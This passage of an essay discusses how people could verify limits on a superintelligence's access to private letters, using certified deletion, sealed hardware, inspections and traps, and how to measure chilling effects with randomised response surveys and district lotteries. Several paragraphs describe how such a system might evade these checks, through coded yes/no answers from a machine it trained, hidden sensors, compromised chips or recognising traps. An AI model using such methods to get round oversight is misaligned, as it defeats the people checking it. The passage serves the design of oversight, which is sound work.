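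Forgetting is especially hard to prove. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) explains that such proof is impossible with ordinary digital data, because anyone can make a perfect copy before deleting the original. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019), Broadbent and Islam partially solve this by encoding an encrypted message in quantum states, which in general cannot be copied. The recipient can then prove that they have given up any chance of reading the message, even if they later get the key.

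Proof of deletion can't show that the superintelligence has forgotten a letter it has already read, so such a proof works only for letters it has never opened. Parliament could send it locked letters, keep the keys, and release a key only if a meter reading looked suspicious. After a year without an alarm, the superintelligence would prove that it had deleted the locked letters.

It might be easier to trust a separate machine than the superintelligence to forget what it reads. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that an inventor and an investor send AI agents to negotiate inside protected hardware, so that the inventor can describe an idea without the investor stealing it. In the version described in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the agents disclose the agreement to the people they represent only if they reach a deal. The investor doesn't learn the secret during the negotiation,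 so nobody has to trust the investor to forget it. Similarly, the superintelligence would have to let the sealed machine read in its place.

People would then need to trust the machine. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip manufacturer, and they leave out attacks that extract secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Neither assumption is safe if the superintelligence designed the chips. Shumailov and colleagues imagine stricter physical checks, in which people could X-ray the hardware and compare it with the blueprints, enclose it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to clear its memory.

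These checks would be easiest on a simple machine, but it might not recognise a well-disguised rival. People could confirm that a complex machine had no radio and still not know what its answers meant. If the superintelligence had trained it, a "no" one day and a "yes" the next could be a coded message about a politician. If people had trained it, the superintelligence might suspect them of teaching it to overlook their own project.

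People can check a limit that withholds information from a superintelligence more easily than a promise that it will forget or not use what it knows, because the promise gives them nothing comparable to inspect. They do need to understand the equipment that withholds the information. For example, they can open a meter that reports only monthly totals and see that it contains no clock or microphone. Garfinkel made a similar point about bomb-sniffing dogs in a 2018 talk. The owner of a bag can see that the police used a dog instead of opening the bag, and can hear whether the dog barked.

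Even withholding information could fail against a superintelligence. It might have sensors too small for anyone to find, or work out what a letter contains from the replies that leave the territory. People could set a trap to detect this. In randomly chosen months, farmers could write to one another about a harvest failure that hadn't happened, while an outside observer watched for unusual purchases of grain. If such purchases tended to fall in those months, that would be evidence that the superintelligence was reading the letters and acting on them. The absence of this pattern would prove much less, since the superintelligence might recognise the trap or read the letters without buying grain.

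The most promising arrangement for the lecturer is therefore to combine chip counts, coarse meter readings and human inspectors, without reading the letters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a comparable approach for countries, which aims to account for all large-scale computing. That would leave out small computers, so if one were enough to build a rival, the superintelligence would have a strong argument for asking to read the letters again.

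### Measuring a chill without watching people

Parliament might prefer to regulate the result directly, by forbidding the superintelligence from causing more than a certain amount of chilling. Someone would then have to measure the chilling, and if they did so by recording what everyone says and teaches, they could cause more of it.

The linguist William Labov met this difficulty when studying everyday speech and called it the *observer's paradox*. He wanted to know how people talk when nobody is systematically observing them, but he could find out only by systematic observation. People tend to speak more formally when they know a linguist is recording them. In one study, Labov asked staff in New York department stores for goods he knew were on the fourth floor, and noted whether they pronounced the "r" in "fourth floor". The staff took him for a customer. Concealing the observer solves the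 problem, but it would be an awkward way to enforce a limit on observation.

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner devised a survey method, now called *randomised response*, in which even the interviewer can't be sure whether a statement is true of a particular person. Suppose researchers in the territory want to know how many people agree with this statement: "In the past year, I gave up something the agreement permits because the superintelligence might notice." Each person spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. It selects the statement with probability 0.75 and its opposite with probability 0.25. The person answers "yes" if the selected version is true of them and "no" if it isn't.

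Let π be the true share of people who gave something up, p the probability that the pointer selects the original statement, and λ the share who answer "yes". Then

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

which rearranges to

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If 35 per cent answer "yes", the estimate is (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 20 per cent. For the whole territory, that would be two million people.

No single answer reveals whether someone is among them. A "yes" raises the chance from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent, and a "no" lowers it to about 8 per cent. The protection weakens if researchers keep asking the same person with new spins, because the answers together reveal more than any one of them, as the clues to the lecturer's opinion did. The method also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for honest answers to a direct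 question. Researchers would need nearly six times as many respondents to match that precision.

The pointer must be hidden from the superintelligence as well as the interviewer, or the superintelligence can work out each person's true answer. Respondents also have to believe it is hidden, which is the same problem of trust on a smaller scale, but a cardboard pointer spun in a closed room is at least easier to understand than a promise about a superintelligence's memory. The method can't count young lecturers who never thought of teaching machine learning, because they don't know they have given anything up. It also relies on people to judge correctly what the agreement permits. A would-be builder who misread it could report being deterred from something forbidden as a chill on something permitted.

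Researchers could look for losses that nobody notices by comparing places where the rules change at different times, which Penney couldn't do with Wikipedia. The territory could divide itself into 40 districts and hold a public lottery to pick 20 where the superintelligence would stop reading letters this year. It would stop in the rest later. The lottery would prevent the superintelligence from choosing districts where teaching was already growing. Researchers could count evening courses in the printed prospectuses that colleges already publish, without collecting anything new about individuals.

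Suppose each district starts with an average of ten courses on machine learning. After two years, the districts with the limit average 14 and those still waiting average 11. The waiting districts show that about one extra course would have appeared anyway, so the estimated effect of the limit is

(14 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 3 courses per district

Chip counts and coarse meter readings would have to continue everywhere, or the engineer could move her project to a district with the limit. Letters between districts would blur the comparison, because a lecturer in a protected district might still worry about what he wrote to a colleague in an unprotected one. If people didn't believe the announcement, teaching would stay the same in both groups, and researchers could mistake that for proof that the reading had never discouraged anyone. Researchers would need to ask people whether they believed the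 announcement, perhaps with Warner's pointer.

A trial of this size can detect only large effects. If the change in the number of courses typically varies between districts by about four, the margin of error is about 2.5 courses. An effect of three courses would be just distinguishable from chance, but an effect of half a course, or 5 per cent, would be far too small to detect. The evidence from Wikipedia suggests that the chilling effect could easily be that small. If a clause forbade it, checking whether the superintelligence had complied would take many more districts or many years of data.
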